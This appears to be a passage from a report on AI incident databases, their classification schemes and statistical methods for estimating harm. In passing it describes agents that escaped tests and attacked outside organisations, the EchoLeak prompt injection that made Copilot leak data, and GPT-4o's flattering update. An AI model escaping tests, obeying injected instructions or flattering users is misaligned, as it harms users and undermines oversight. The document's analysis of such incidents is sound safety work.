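The search improved the database by adding news of incidents in Kosovo that English-speaking researchers would otherwise have missed. It also made the totals harder to compare over time, because a database that keeps filling gaps in its coverage will grow even if the rate of harm does not.

Funding is a continuing problem for the AIID. Its founder reports in *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) that the database had more than 400,000 active users in 2025 and that its hosting costs jumped that December. In November, users had transferred enough data to download the whole database almost 80,000 times. McGregor doubts that philanthropic grants suit routine maintenance, so the Collaborative has started a one-year trial of sponsorship by companies that help others manage AI risk and comply with regulations.

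Sponsors get early access to data and direct input into the database's development. Sponsorship avoids dependence on AI developers, whose failures the database records. But compliance companies sell more services when AI looks dangerous, so they have an interest in how the database presents incidents. The complete public download is a useful protection because outsiders can compare versions and see what changed.

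### The OECD monitor

The OECD's monitor uses software to do what Atherton does by hand. A news service called Event Registry supplies groups of articles about the same event. Language models then classify each group as an incident, a hazard or neither, and write a summary with the reasons for the label. The monitor grew from about 19,027 entries in mid-November 2026 to about 19,660 in early December, gaining around 630 in three weeks, more than the AI Incident Database had added in the previous year.

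The speed reduces accuracy. Of 20 entries dated 4 and 5 December in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the software labelled 12 as hazards. One was a speech in which the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, warned of catastrophic risks from AI. In another, Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, warned of human extinction. A third combined Samsung's plan to show a humanoid robot with proposed Chinese rules on emotional attachment to robots.

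A speech about danger does not fit the OECD's definition of a hazard well, because the speech will not hurt anyone. The software seems to classify articles by their subject instead of the event they report. When the cryptocurrency exchange Binance set aside $10 million to prepare for AI that could break encryption, the software recorded this protective measure as a hazard.

One news story can also produce many entries. Six of the 12 hazards concerned the possibility that AI would break encryption, and two of those covered the same fall in bitcoin's price. An entry from 1 December covers a forecast, which the OECD monitor's summary calls speculative, that advanced AI could wipe out up to $500 trillion in asset values.

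Mistakes in the incident category matter more, because readers will take those entries as evidence of harm. In Taiwan, a fraudster used AI-generated pictures to ask an 81-year-old man for money, but bank staff and the police stopped the man from losing any. Under the OECD's definition, such a near miss should normally be classed as a hazard. The software labelled it an incident, even though it described the harm as "narrowly averted".

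Another entry, from 1 December, describes OpenAI's models breaking into a company network in Britain, but the network was a simulation built for a test. The same entry covers a real breach of Canadian government systems, which also has a separate entry. In July, the software logged job losses at an unnamed company as an incident, although its entry described the claim as anonymous and unverified.

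The monitor is still useful for finding cases. Its early December entries came from Korea, Vietnam, Hungary and Brazil as well as from English-speaking countries, and researchers can discard the bad entries. The OECD accurately labels it a beta version and an automated monitor of "media discourse". Its total can mislead if used as a count of events. When researchers searched it for cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025, they found 77 matching entries but only three separate individual cases.

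*A pragmatic classification framework* identifies one technical cause of duplicate entries. The monitor processes news in a rolling four-day window, so it may record an article that appears a week after the others as a new incident. The paper also argues that even a database that counts some incidents twice probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm, because so many other incidents go unreported. That may be true of AI harm as a whole, but it is unsafe to treat the count for a narrow category as a lower bound until somebody has removed the duplicates.

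The OECD also charts incidents and hazards as a share of all AI news, and notes that the share has fallen even though incidents get more attention. This corrects for growth in reporting about AI but not for exposure, because a year with many product launches would lower the share without making any product safer.

### The AIAAIC Repository

Charlie Pownall, a communications adviser, founded AIAAIC. Anyone can submit a case, and volunteers maintain the entries in an open spreadsheet.

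In 2024, CSET said existing AI incident databases relied on citizens' reports, volunteers for data entry and irregular donations. This description fits AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database better than the OECD's monitor. Volunteers can review a story more carefully than the OECD's software, but they can't process nearly as many. AIAAIC's repository also includes controversies, so it is a good place to look for systems that people objected to before anyone proved harm.

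### Escaped agents in two databases

AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but anyone counting incidents by month in the OECD's monitor would find the breach under December. The monitor's software created the entry on 4 December from news that the European Commission was preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had escaped from tests and attacked outside organisations. The entry merges the two companies' cases and gives the type of harm as "Other".

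Under the AI Incident Database's rules, an editor should treat news of the investigation as a later development. The editor would add the article to the records of the original breaches, and the number of incidents would stay the same. This is slower, because someone has to recognise which earlier event the article is about, but it keeps the date of the harm separate from the date of the news.

The AI Incident Database takes the same approach in its record of a later escape, Incident 1828. In late October 2026, agents run by Trajectory Labs, a safety-testing company, tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated its staff. The record combines three events, names the operator and the target, and links to Epoch's account. Epoch did not name the models because it had not verified which ones were involved, so an engineer at an AI company cannot tell from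 the record whether their company's model was responsible.

In both databases, a single entry can represent very different amounts of harm. The OECD's monitor has one entry for the Taiwanese man who lost nothing, and the AI Incident Database has one entry, number 1824, for a Taiwanese fraud ring that allegedly used voice-changing software to cheat more than 20,000 people out of at least $28 million.

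### How the schemes classify an incident

To find patterns, researchers need to sort the records. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, each of which asks a different question about the same event. Here is how they might classify the pharmacy chatbot's wrong dose:

| Scheme | What it asks | Likely answer for the wrong dose |
|---|---|---|
| CSET harm framework | What harm occurred, and to whom? | Tangible harm to a child's health |
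| Goals, Methods and Failures | What was the system for, how did it work, and what went wrong technically? | Answering questions; a language model; possibly an arithmetic error |
| MIT causal scheme | Did a person or an AI cause it, on purpose or not, before or after release? | AI, unintentional, after release |
| MIT domain scheme | Which of seven kinds of risk was it? | AI system safety, failures and limitations |

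The CSET framework calls harm tangible if somebody can observe the injury, loss or damage. Intangible harm, such as a violation of rights, often depends on social norms, and annotators may be unable to tell whether it happened. CSET has two people classify each incident independently. According to Paeth and colleagues, repeatedly revising the definitions reduced disagreements between annotators but did not remove them.

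The Goals, Methods and Failures scheme deals with uncertainty more directly. Annotators mark each answer as "known" or "potential", quote the passage they relied on and explain their choice. A newspaper story about the sick child might support only a "potential" arithmetic error. If the developer later published the cause, an editor could change the label to "known".

By 2024, annotators had applied the CSET framework to 214 incidents and the Goals, Methods and Failures scheme to 188, each less than a third of the AI Incident Database. Sidhu and colleagues found in 2026 that nobody had applied any of the schemes to the full database. One reason is that careful classification by two people takes far longer than adding an article. CSET also meant its framework mainly to illustrate what annotation could do.

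Some incidents also do not fit the Goals, Methods and Failures scheme. A convincing fake video is a technical success for the system that made it, so there is no technical failure to record. New technology can also make categories outdated. Sidhu and colleagues note that a scheme based on the methods of the early 2010s would now put most incidents under "other", but frequent changes to the categories would make it hard to compare years.

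Having several schemes is reasonable, since a regulator may care about who was hurt and an engineer about what broke. The problem is partial coverage, because a researcher who combines two schemes can use only the incidents classified under both.

### Letting language models do the sorting

The MIT AI Incident Tracker tries to solve the labour problem by using language models to classify the reports in the AI Incident Database. It collects no incidents of its own. The models classify each report under five schemes: the MIT causal scheme, the MIT domain scheme, a more detailed version of the domain scheme with 24 subdomains, the risk levels of the EU AI Act, and a severity scale from 1 to 5 for each of ten types of harm.

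To check the models, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight of them with two human experts on ten incidents. The experts first worked separately and then agreed on a final answer. Their separate severity scores had a weighted kappa of 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, so they often disagreed about how bad an incident was.

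The models did worst on the EU risk levels, where four of the eight agreed with the reviewers' final answers less often than expected by chance. The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning and suggest clearer instructions. With these instructions, Opus matched or exceeded the agreement between the two humans on all five schemes.

This result is encouraging but weak. The researchers improved the instructions using the same ten incidents they used to measure the improvement, and one changed answer moves some scores by ten percentage points. Matching human agreement on severity is also a modest achievement, because the humans agreed so little about it. The team plans a larger study, with some incidents held back for testing.

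An earlier analysis on the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* page classed 51% of reported incidents as intentional. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 329 of the 426 incidents involving malicious actors. Only 2% of all incidents occurred before release. The last figure is a poor measure of how often systems fail in testing, because companies rarely tell journalists about flaws they find and fix before release.

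### Records of flaws and attacks

The AI Vulnerability Database collects flaws instead of incidents. It is modelled on the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme, which gives each publicly known software flaw a standard identifier so that companies and researchers know they are discussing the same one. The faulty unit conversion could be entered in such a database while the chatbot was still in testing. An entry often does not show whether anyone has exploited the flaw in practice.

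MITRE, the US non-profit that runs the older vulnerability programme, started a scheme in 2024 for sharing reports of AI security incidents. Participants can report attacks on their AI systems confidentially, and MITRE passes anonymised accounts to other members. Companies may tell MITRE about incidents they would never disclose publicly, but the public cannot use the records to check on the companies.

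In a talk at NIST in May 2026, McGregor argued that security failures are commercially simpler than other AI failures because companies already work together on security. An attack has an outside culprit and may threaten several companies at once, but when a chatbot gives the wrong dose for a medicine, the company that made it has nobody else to blame.

### What the records leave out

*A pragmatic classification framework* describes six stages that an incident must pass through to reach a public database. Somebody must be able to detect the harm, connect it with AI, record it and get the record to a person who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit its definition of an incident. Losses compound across the stages, so if half of the incidents reaching each stage passed it, fewer than 2% would pass all six.

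Some kinds of incident are also more likely to go unrecorded than others. A shocking answer from an American chatbot may spread online within hours, while a credit-scoring model in a country where few people speak English may penalise certain neighbourhoods for years and be replaced without anyone noticing the pattern. The database would then contain the chatbot's answer but not the unfair lending, which may have done far more damage.

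Paeth and colleagues describe several of these gaps from the editors' perspective. Some harms have no clear beginning or end. In the Netherlands, authorities wrongly accused families of benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children went into foster care. The editors could not establish exactly when the faulty parts of the system came into use, and the harm to the families continued after the accusations stopped. A single record for the whole scandal doesn't show how many victims there were, but a separate record for each family would need information that no public source has.

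Other harms may not be visible in any single person's life. The database includes an allegation that YouTube disproportionately recommended videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. Even if these recommendations damaged public debate, an editor would struggle to name anyone a particular video had harmed.

Incident records lack causes more often than effects, because journalists can interview a victim but usually cannot inspect a model or its logs. Paeth and colleagues distinguish facts that are unavailable to the public from facts that nobody can recover, for instance because the company never logged them. Compulsory reporting could supply only the first kind. Paeth and colleagues argue that editors should record their uncertainty, as in the Goals, Methods and Failures scheme, rather than wait for complete information.

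Public databases sometimes include near misses. In Incident 1374, an alert, reportedly from an AI system, led staff to begin potentially unsuitable treatment for a dialysis patient before a clinician intervened. But reporters are unlikely to cover a pharmacist correcting a chatbot's dose over the phone, so a database based on news will contain only a small fraction of such cases.

How well the databases cover different languages depends partly on how hard editors search. In early 2026 Atherton searched news and fact-checking sites in south-eastern Europe and found fake medical advertisements that had appeared in Croatia and Bulgaria as far back as 2023. The advertisements used the faces of local doctors and public figures, whom a foreign reader would not recognise. That one editor found so many suggests similar gaps in the coverage of other countries, but gives no way to estimate their size.

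### What people have done with the data

Even incomplete records can show that something has happened and how. In February 2026, the Guardian used the AI Incident Database's analysis to report that deepfake fraud had reached an industrial scale. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) reports that the database also helped shape the OECD's common reporting framework, which led to work on international standards. The 2026 World Disasters Report used results from MIT's tracker.

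A standards committee needs varied examples, so missing cases matter little as long as the main types are included. Showing that fraud has grown, however, requires comparable coverage over time, which the database does not have. The Guardian's conclusion may well be right, but police records or surveys of victims would be stronger evidence for it.

A company planning a new product may benefit most directly. The AI Incident Database uses the Goals, Methods and Failures labels to produce risk checklists, which show past incidents involving similar systems. The pharmacy chain could have searched for medical chatbots before it launched its own. One earlier dosing error would have been reason enough to test the conversion, even though the search could not have shown how common such errors were.

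### Why companies and governments hold back

McGregor hoped that companies and governments would build their own databases and share the contents. Eight years after the work began, he writes that this has not happened as he hoped. He mainly blames liability, because victims' lawyers may be able to obtain a company's records of harm. In March 2026, a US jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending.

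Many companies collect complaints, bug reports and flagged outputs, which serve some of the same purposes without mentioning harm. McGregor advises them to also record incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn each one into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This could get the pharmacy's chatbot repaired, but it would not help another company whose chatbot had the same fault, and it might keep evidence from the families of the children who fell ill.

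McGregor also argues for openness by appealing to companies' self-interest. Without good government statistics, he said in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, the public will blame even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible. Careful developers would gain from figures that distinguished them from careless ones, but voluntary reporting is unlikely to produce such figures because careless developers would lose from the comparison.

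He advises governments to begin with AI security incidents and to label the data clearly as such. Agencies already know how to coordinate reports of software flaws, and companies resist this less than they resist records that could help people sue them. Governments could add other safety incidents once they had the staff and experience. A bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define the kinds of incident and open a path towards federal reporting.

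Starting with security is politically sensible, but it would leave the pharmacy chatbot case until the second stage, since nobody attacked the chatbot. Governments can partly fill this gap by recording accidents with the AI they use themselves, as McGregor's NIST talk suggests. Shaffer Shane makes a similar suggestion for the UK. Governments may also have access to the logs that newspapers lack.

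## How incident records are analysed

The number of reports about an AI system in a given year is the product of three quantities:

reports = reporting rate × exposure × harm per exposure

For the pharmacy chatbot, exposure is the number of conversations about doses. Suppose people report five wrong doses in the first year and ten in the second. Any of the last three rows of the table below could explain the increase.

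| | Conversations | Wrong doses per million | Wrong doses | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1 million | 10 | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Second year, if use grew and the chatbot improved | 4 million | 5 | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Second year, if people reported more | 1 million | 10 | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| Second year, if the chatbot got worse | 1 million | 20 | 20 | 50% | 10 |

If use of the chatbot grew fourfold while its error rate per conversation halved, it would give twice as many wrong doses in total. The engineer who repaired the conversion needs the error rate, while a poison control centre planning its staffing needs the total.

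Comparing the number of incidents in two years is easier than estimating the number in either one, because the reporting rate cancels out if it stays the same. The analyst then doesn't need to know whether people report 50% of incidents or 1%. The comparison can mislead if the reporting rate changes, for instance because newspapers have started to cover chatbots.

Reporting rates also differ between companies and between kinds of harm. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which catalogues publicly disclosed failures of AI agents, warns that its counts depend on which companies publish their failures. Those with mature disclosure programmes are more visible, so ranking companies by number of incidents would penalise them for disclosing failures. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, adds that slow-building harms such as emotional dependence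 on a chatbot are probably under-counted.

Analysts can draw some conclusions from a catalogue without knowing how common each failure is, such as which failures existing tests leave out. InjecAgent, which tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent, has 1,054 cases, but they fall into only three of the registry's twelve categories for the part of the system involved. A developer can then write tests for the other nine.

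### Dividing incidents by usage

Insurers would like a figure for AI similar to road deaths per mile. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to approximate one in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Their incident index combines records from the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and figures from OpenAI and Anthropic on banned accounts and similar measures. Their usage index combines user numbers, messages, the amount of text processed and business spending on models. From 2023 to 2025, the incident index rose to 3.8 times its starting value and the usage index to 19 times, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by about 80%. They take this as a sign that the most advanced AI is becoming more reliable per unit of usage, though they call the index's validity weak.

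Incidents in the AI Incident Database roughly doubled over the period while business spending on models grew 25-fold. A falling reporting rate would produce the same result as a falling rate of harm. If harm had also grown 25-fold, a handful of editors could not have recorded it all. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing under-reporting outweighs the effect of extra media attention. Their one comparison within a single company, OpenAI, shows a much smaller improvement. Its moderation figures grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 and ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only about 12%. Better detection may have inflated the moderation figures, which would hide some real improvement.

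Companies testing driverless cars in California must report every collision, so their reports can be used to check incident counts based on news coverage directly. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared these reports with the AI Incident Database's records of driverless car incidents from 2019 to early 2025. The correlation between the monthly figures was 0.12, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for late reporting did not produce a significant match. When the researchers used each source to sort the months into phases such as "rapid expansion", the two sources gave the same phase in 15% of months, compared with 10% expected by chance.

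Some of this mismatch is harmless. Journalists cover severe crashes, while the state also counts minor ones, and the two need not rise and fall together. But because of the mismatch, dividing news-based counts by mileage would not have revealed the trend in collisions. Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should interpret the records using what they know about the industry. From reading the reports, Abraham and colleagues could identify when Cruise entered and left the California market, which the counts alone did not show. But they already knew this history, so this is a weak test of how well experts would do with an unfamiliar technology.

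### A question precise enough to answer

Mengesha and colleagues, in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, estimate harm and exposure separately and allow the analyst to give no answer. They start with a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event to count, and over what period. For example, "Are pharmacy chatbots dangerous?" might become "Among parents who ask a pharmacy chatbot for a dose, how many receive a wrong one per year?"

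The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for two periods, using the best evidence available:

| Tier | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | A direct count from an authoritative source, such as crash reports filed with a regulator |
| 2 | An estimate pieced together from several partial sources |
| 3 | A plausible range from experts |
| 4 | No estimate, because the range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts cannot agree |

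The weaker of the two estimates determines the confidence in the result. If both trends are clear enough, the answer is one of four trajectories:

| | Harm per exposure falls | Harm per exposure rises |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rises | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falls | Receding | Concentrating |

"Mitigating" means that harm per use has fallen while use has grown, so total harm may still be rising.

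### Chatbots and self-harm

The main worked example concerns conversations in which people in the US seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The question is in how many of them per year the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. No authoritative source counts these conversations, so the researchers built a tier 2 estimate in three steps:

1. They estimated how many people in the US use chatbots each week, from ChatGPT's total users, the 18% of them who are in the US, and ChatGPT's share of web traffic to such services. The number rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
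2. They multiplied this by 0.15%, which is OpenAI's figure for the share of weekly users whose conversations contain explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This gave about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. They multiplied each month's conversations by the share of bad responses from ChatGPT's default model, which they derived from OpenAI's test results. They used 60% until July 2025, 20% for August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year. This gave 2.4 million harmful responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

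Harmful responses rose by two-thirds while conversations tripled, so the harmful share fell from 60% to 33%. The share is now about 0.56 of its former level, which makes the trajectory "mitigating". (The paper divides the two percentages the wrong way round.)

The number of users has little effect on this fall because it is used to calculate both the harm and the exposure. The drop from 60% to 33% essentially comes from OpenAI's test results, averaged over the months, so the finding that chatbots became safer per conversation depends on OpenAI's assessment of its own models. OpenAI ran those tests on "challenging" conversations. If its models do better in ordinary ones, the estimates of 2.4 million and 4 million are both too high, and the improvement could be larger or smaller than in the tests.

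The estimate also assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. If they instead handled 40% of these conversations in 2025 and had not improved at all, there would be about 5.3 million harmful responses, or 44% of conversations, which is still an improvement on 60%. However, things can get worse for some groups even when the average improves. Many of the best-known deaths involved teenagers, who are drawn to services with invented characters designed to agree with them. Safeguards can also weaken over very long conversations, which short tests would miss.

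### What the 58.6% means

Mengesha and colleagues also quantify their confidence. They judged that each harm estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of two, and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They used a computer to draw many sets of values, mostly within those ranges, and classify each set. The resulting weights were 58.6% for "mitigating", 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating".

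With these inputs, harm per conversation falls in about 82% of the draws and rises in about 14%. The method subtracts 14 from 82, treats only the resulting 68% as classifiable, and divides it between "mitigating" and "escalating" in proportion to the draws. The 58.6% for "mitigating" is therefore not the probability that chatbots became safer per conversation. This deliberately cautious way of reporting disagreement between draws makes the finding look less certain than the draws do.

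The draws also treat errors in harm and exposure as unrelated, although the researchers calculated one from the other. A mistake in the number of users would change both but barely change the rate. The main uncertainty is in the share of bad responses, and the factor of two that covers it is a rough judgement, so the decimal place in 58.6% means little.

### One question, two databases

To get a minimum count, the researchers also used a language model to search two public databases, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor. They then removed duplicates and general stories from the OECD results.

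| Source | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database: matching records | 2 | 12 |
| AI Incident Database: harms described in them | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| OECD monitor: matching entries | 8 | 77 |
| OECD monitor: harms left after the clean-up | 1 | 4 |
| Estimate from OpenAI's figures | 2.4 million | 4 million |

Two records, neither of which describes a single event, account for nearly all of the jump in the AI Incident Database. One covers an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other covers an assessment of chatbot characters that promote various harms. Six of the other ten records concern individual people, which is much closer to the cleaned OECD figure.

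The count rises in every row, and Mengesha and colleagues say the databases agree with the direction of their estimate. This agreement adds little support for the estimate. Lawsuits over chatbots and suicide were attracting reporters during the same period, so the reporting rate probably rose too. The largest database figure and the main estimate also both draw on OpenAI's own statements. The researchers' search tool is designed to report no trend if either year has fewer than three matches, and the AI Incident Database had two for 2024.

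The databases and the estimate also count different things. Reporters write about people who died or were injured, whereas the estimate counts bad responses, most of which no outsider sees. Neither figure measures how many people hurt themselves because of a chatbot.

### Questions the method could not answer

The method works better when a regulator counts the harm. Reported crashes of automated cars nearly doubled from 2024 to 2025, but the researchers estimate that miles driven rose from 57 million to 187 million, so reports fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. A higher reporting threshold introduced in mid-2025 may explain part of that fall.

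For three other questions, the researchers abstained:

- **AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms.** Recorded breaches at firms with at least 1,000 employees fell from 117 to 50 in one annual dataset, while breaches across the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Most of the sector's records did not give the firm's size, and no source said which attacks used AI. Nobody knows how many attacks failed.
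- **Wrongful arrests after a false face recognition match.** Campaigners have documented about two cases a year in the US. State and local police make most of the searches, and nobody keeps a full count of them.
- **Investment scams using deepfakes.** Complaints about investment fraud to the FBI, the US federal police, rose from about 48,000 to 73,000. Only the 2025 figures identify complaints that mention AI, and older surveys suggest that about one fraud victim in 20 complains to an official body or consumer organisation. The number of people whom scammers approached is unknown.

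Two of these involve deliberate attacks, where exposure is hardest to measure because attackers do not report their attempts. This is a serious limitation because fraud and hacking are among the most common malicious uses of AI. But abstaining shows which number is missing. For example, a count of police face recognition searches would help answer the second question more than another dozen newspaper stories about arrests.

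### Taking one failure apart

Incident rates can show engineers that something has changed, but they need to examine individual cases to find out what to repair. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the possible causes into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data, its standing instructions and the software around the model. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information available. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting. The term describes behaviour and does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

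One case that has been analysed is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it.

| Group | What the public account suggests | Records that would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
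| System | The surrounding software neither caught the malicious email nor blocked the disclosure | Design documents, change logs and logs from each filter |
| Context | The attacker's text reached an inbox that Copilot could read | The email, and a list of the data and tools within Copilot's reach |
| Cognitive | Copilot mistook the hidden text for a user's request, or recognised it and complied anyway | The model's written reasoning, the prompts it received and its outputs |

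The two possibilities in the last row need different fixes. Copilot needs a better way to tell instructions from ordinary content if it mistook the text for a request, or training in whose instructions to follow if it recognised the attack and complied. Outsiders cannot tell which happened, or whether Microsoft's fix addressed the cause. Even the model's written reasoning would not be conclusive, because it does not always match the process that produced the action.

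Investigators also need the exact version of the model and its settings so that they can run the case again. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep complete logs for a set period, and keep them longer for risky uses, such as agents that can spend a customer's money. Some business customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing, so there may be no log to examine after an incident involving one of them.

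Investigators with full access to the records may still be unable to determine what caused an incident. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI had all the records, but concluded only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, might have caused the problem in combination. If OpenAI had been required to report a single "root cause" on an incident form, its answer would have been misleading.

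Close analysis also improves the statistics. Ezell and colleagues cite two crashes of the same kind of driverless car, one after unexpected braking and the other after it misidentified a stop sign. A database that sorts by harm would put both under "collision", so an analyst might look for one fault when there were two. Language models can suggest causes from news reports, as in one project described by Sidhu and colleagues, but an engineer still needs the logs to test those suggestions.

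### Estimating what nobody reported

If several organisations keep separate lists of the same kind of incident, analysts can use the overlap between the lists to estimate how many incidents are missing from all of them. Ecologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals.

Suppose a poison control centre knows of 60 wrong doses from the pharmacy chatbot, the developer knows of 40, and 12 are on both lists. The centre therefore knows of 12 of the developer's 40 cases, or 30%. If it also knows of 30% of all cases, the total is 60 ÷ 0.3 = 200. In general,

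total ≈ (cases on list A × cases on list B) ÷ cases on both

The two lists together contain 88 different cases, which leaves 112 that neither organisation heard about.

This method works only if being on one list does not change a case's chance of being on the other. If the centre's staff advise callers to complain to the developer, the overlap might be 24, and the formula would give a total of 100. Severe cases are also more likely to reach both lists, which again makes the estimate too low. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor would be a poor pair because both depend on the news. A large overlap might only mean that both contain incidents from the same news stories, and an incident that no journalist covered would have almost no chance of appearing in either.

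With three or more lists, analysts can allow for some of the links between them, but they must still make an assumption that they cannot test with the data. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses several reporting systems to estimate how many deadly incidents none of them recorded and how many people died in those incidents. The second estimate matters because unrecorded incidents may be smaller than recorded ones.

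Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method on AI agents whose true number of actions was known. Some logs lost records when parts of the system crashed. The 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs, but in only ten when the estimate used the two activity logs without a record of the changes the agents had left behind. The estimate therefore needed a different kind of evidence, which suggests pairing a developer's logs with hospital records rather than with a second set of logs.

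In a simulation where the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that left no visible change, the interval contained the true number only 19% of the time. It was barely wider than before, so the analyst could not have detected the failure from the result.

### Forecasting from incident records

Epidemiologists, aviation analysts and shipping analysts routinely forecast incidents, but Sidhu and colleagues find that most analysis of AI incidents is still a search for patterns and causes in past cases. Reporting delays are one practical obstacle to forecasting. In the records that Abraham and colleagues studied, driverless car incidents appeared an average of 170 days late, so counts for the latest months are always too low. Analysts can correct for this if the delays are stable. If 60% of incidents normally appear within three months, 12 reports after three months suggest a final total of about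 20.

Choosing a forecasting model is difficult. Abraham and colleagues fitted three models to the same series of deepfake incidents and got forecasts of 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 incidents a month. The past records fit more than one of the models, so they don't show which forecast a government should use to plan its response. *Modeling Sparse and Bursty Vulnerability Sightings* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2025) describes a similar problem in forecasting how often people would observe particular software flaws. A standard time-series model was unreliable for these sightings, which were rare and came in bursts. For short-term forecasts, the paper suggests simpler curves that assume activity fades after a burst.

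Even a good forecast from a public database predicts the number of future records rather than the amount of harm. The records added by the editor's search of the Kosovan press, for example, would have appeared in a forecasting model as a rise in harm. A kind of failure that has never occurred has no past records to forecast from, and a run of zero reports gives only an upper bound on how often it happens, which depends on the reporting rate.

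A developer can use its own data to make better forecasts by forecasting exposure and harm per exposure separately. This advantage lasts only until the developer replaces the model, because it must then estimate the error rate again.

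## Turning findings into changed practice

Engineers can find the faulty conversion in the pharmacy chatbot, describe it in an incident record and never repair it. Researchers who have followed incident reports found that the feedback process most often stopped after someone had recorded the failure but before anyone changed the system.

The best evidence comes from hospitals. Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey (2015) reviewed 43 studies in *How Effective Are Incident-Reporting Systems for Improving Patient Safety?* Eight compared reporting systems with other ways of finding errors, and gave no strong evidence that reporting worked better. The other 35 looked at the effects of reporting. Some hospitals had changed procedures or clinical settings, but the reviewers found little evidence that patients were harmed less or that managers had changed the conditions behind the errors.

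This doesn't prove that reporting fails, because serious injuries are rare on any one ward and a small study can easily miss a real improvement. But it fits a complaint by the safety researcher Carl Macrae. His paper *The problem with incident reporting* (2016) argues that health services copied aviation's reporting systems but focused on collecting as many reports as possible, and put too little effort into investigating them. Macrae thinks a report is useful mainly because it prompts someone to investigate and improve something.

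Software flaws show the same bottleneck. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in other people's software. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% were marked as fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The true share may be higher, since some reports were probably recent and a maintainer can fix a flaw without anyone updating the ledger. Still, a maintainer who receives ten reports a week and can handle four falls six further behind each week, and finding flaws faster only lengthens the queue. The Frontier Model Forum concludes more generally that a duty to report incidents does not create the capacity to respond to them, and advises institutions to build both together.

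### What a complete correction contains

A corrective action is a change made in response to an incident, with a check that the change worked. A complete one has six parts, shown here for the pharmacy chatbot.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Cause | The language model does the arithmetic itself, and the dose checker has no limits for small children |
| Change | A calculator converts the units, and the checker blocks any dose too high for the child's weight |
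| Owner | The developer's head of engineering for the calculator, the chain's chief pharmacist for the checker |
| Deadline | Dosing answers switched off today, both changes finished in two weeks |
| Test | The original questions, then new ones with other medicines and units, then a count of wrong doses in use |
| New estimate or threshold | A revised error rate, and the rate at which the pharmacy switches dosing answers off again |

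Each task needs a named owner and a deadline. The pharmacy and the developer each control part of the fault, so without named owners they could each wait for the other to act. The immediate step needs its own deadline because parents are asking about doses while the engineers work.

It is easy to test a repair on too few answers. Suppose the old error rate was one wrong dose per 100,000 answers and the next 100,000 answers are all correct. If the repair had done nothing, the chance of that clean run would still be about 37%. By the rule of three, the company needs roughly 300,000 correct answers in a row to rule out the old rate with 95% confidence. Until then, questions designed to trigger the old fault provide better evidence.

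### The flattering GPT-4o update

The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT in April 2025 flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of how the company responded.

The first warning came before release, when some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company had no specific release test for flattery. Its standard test results looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update rather than hold it back on the testers' impressions alone, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

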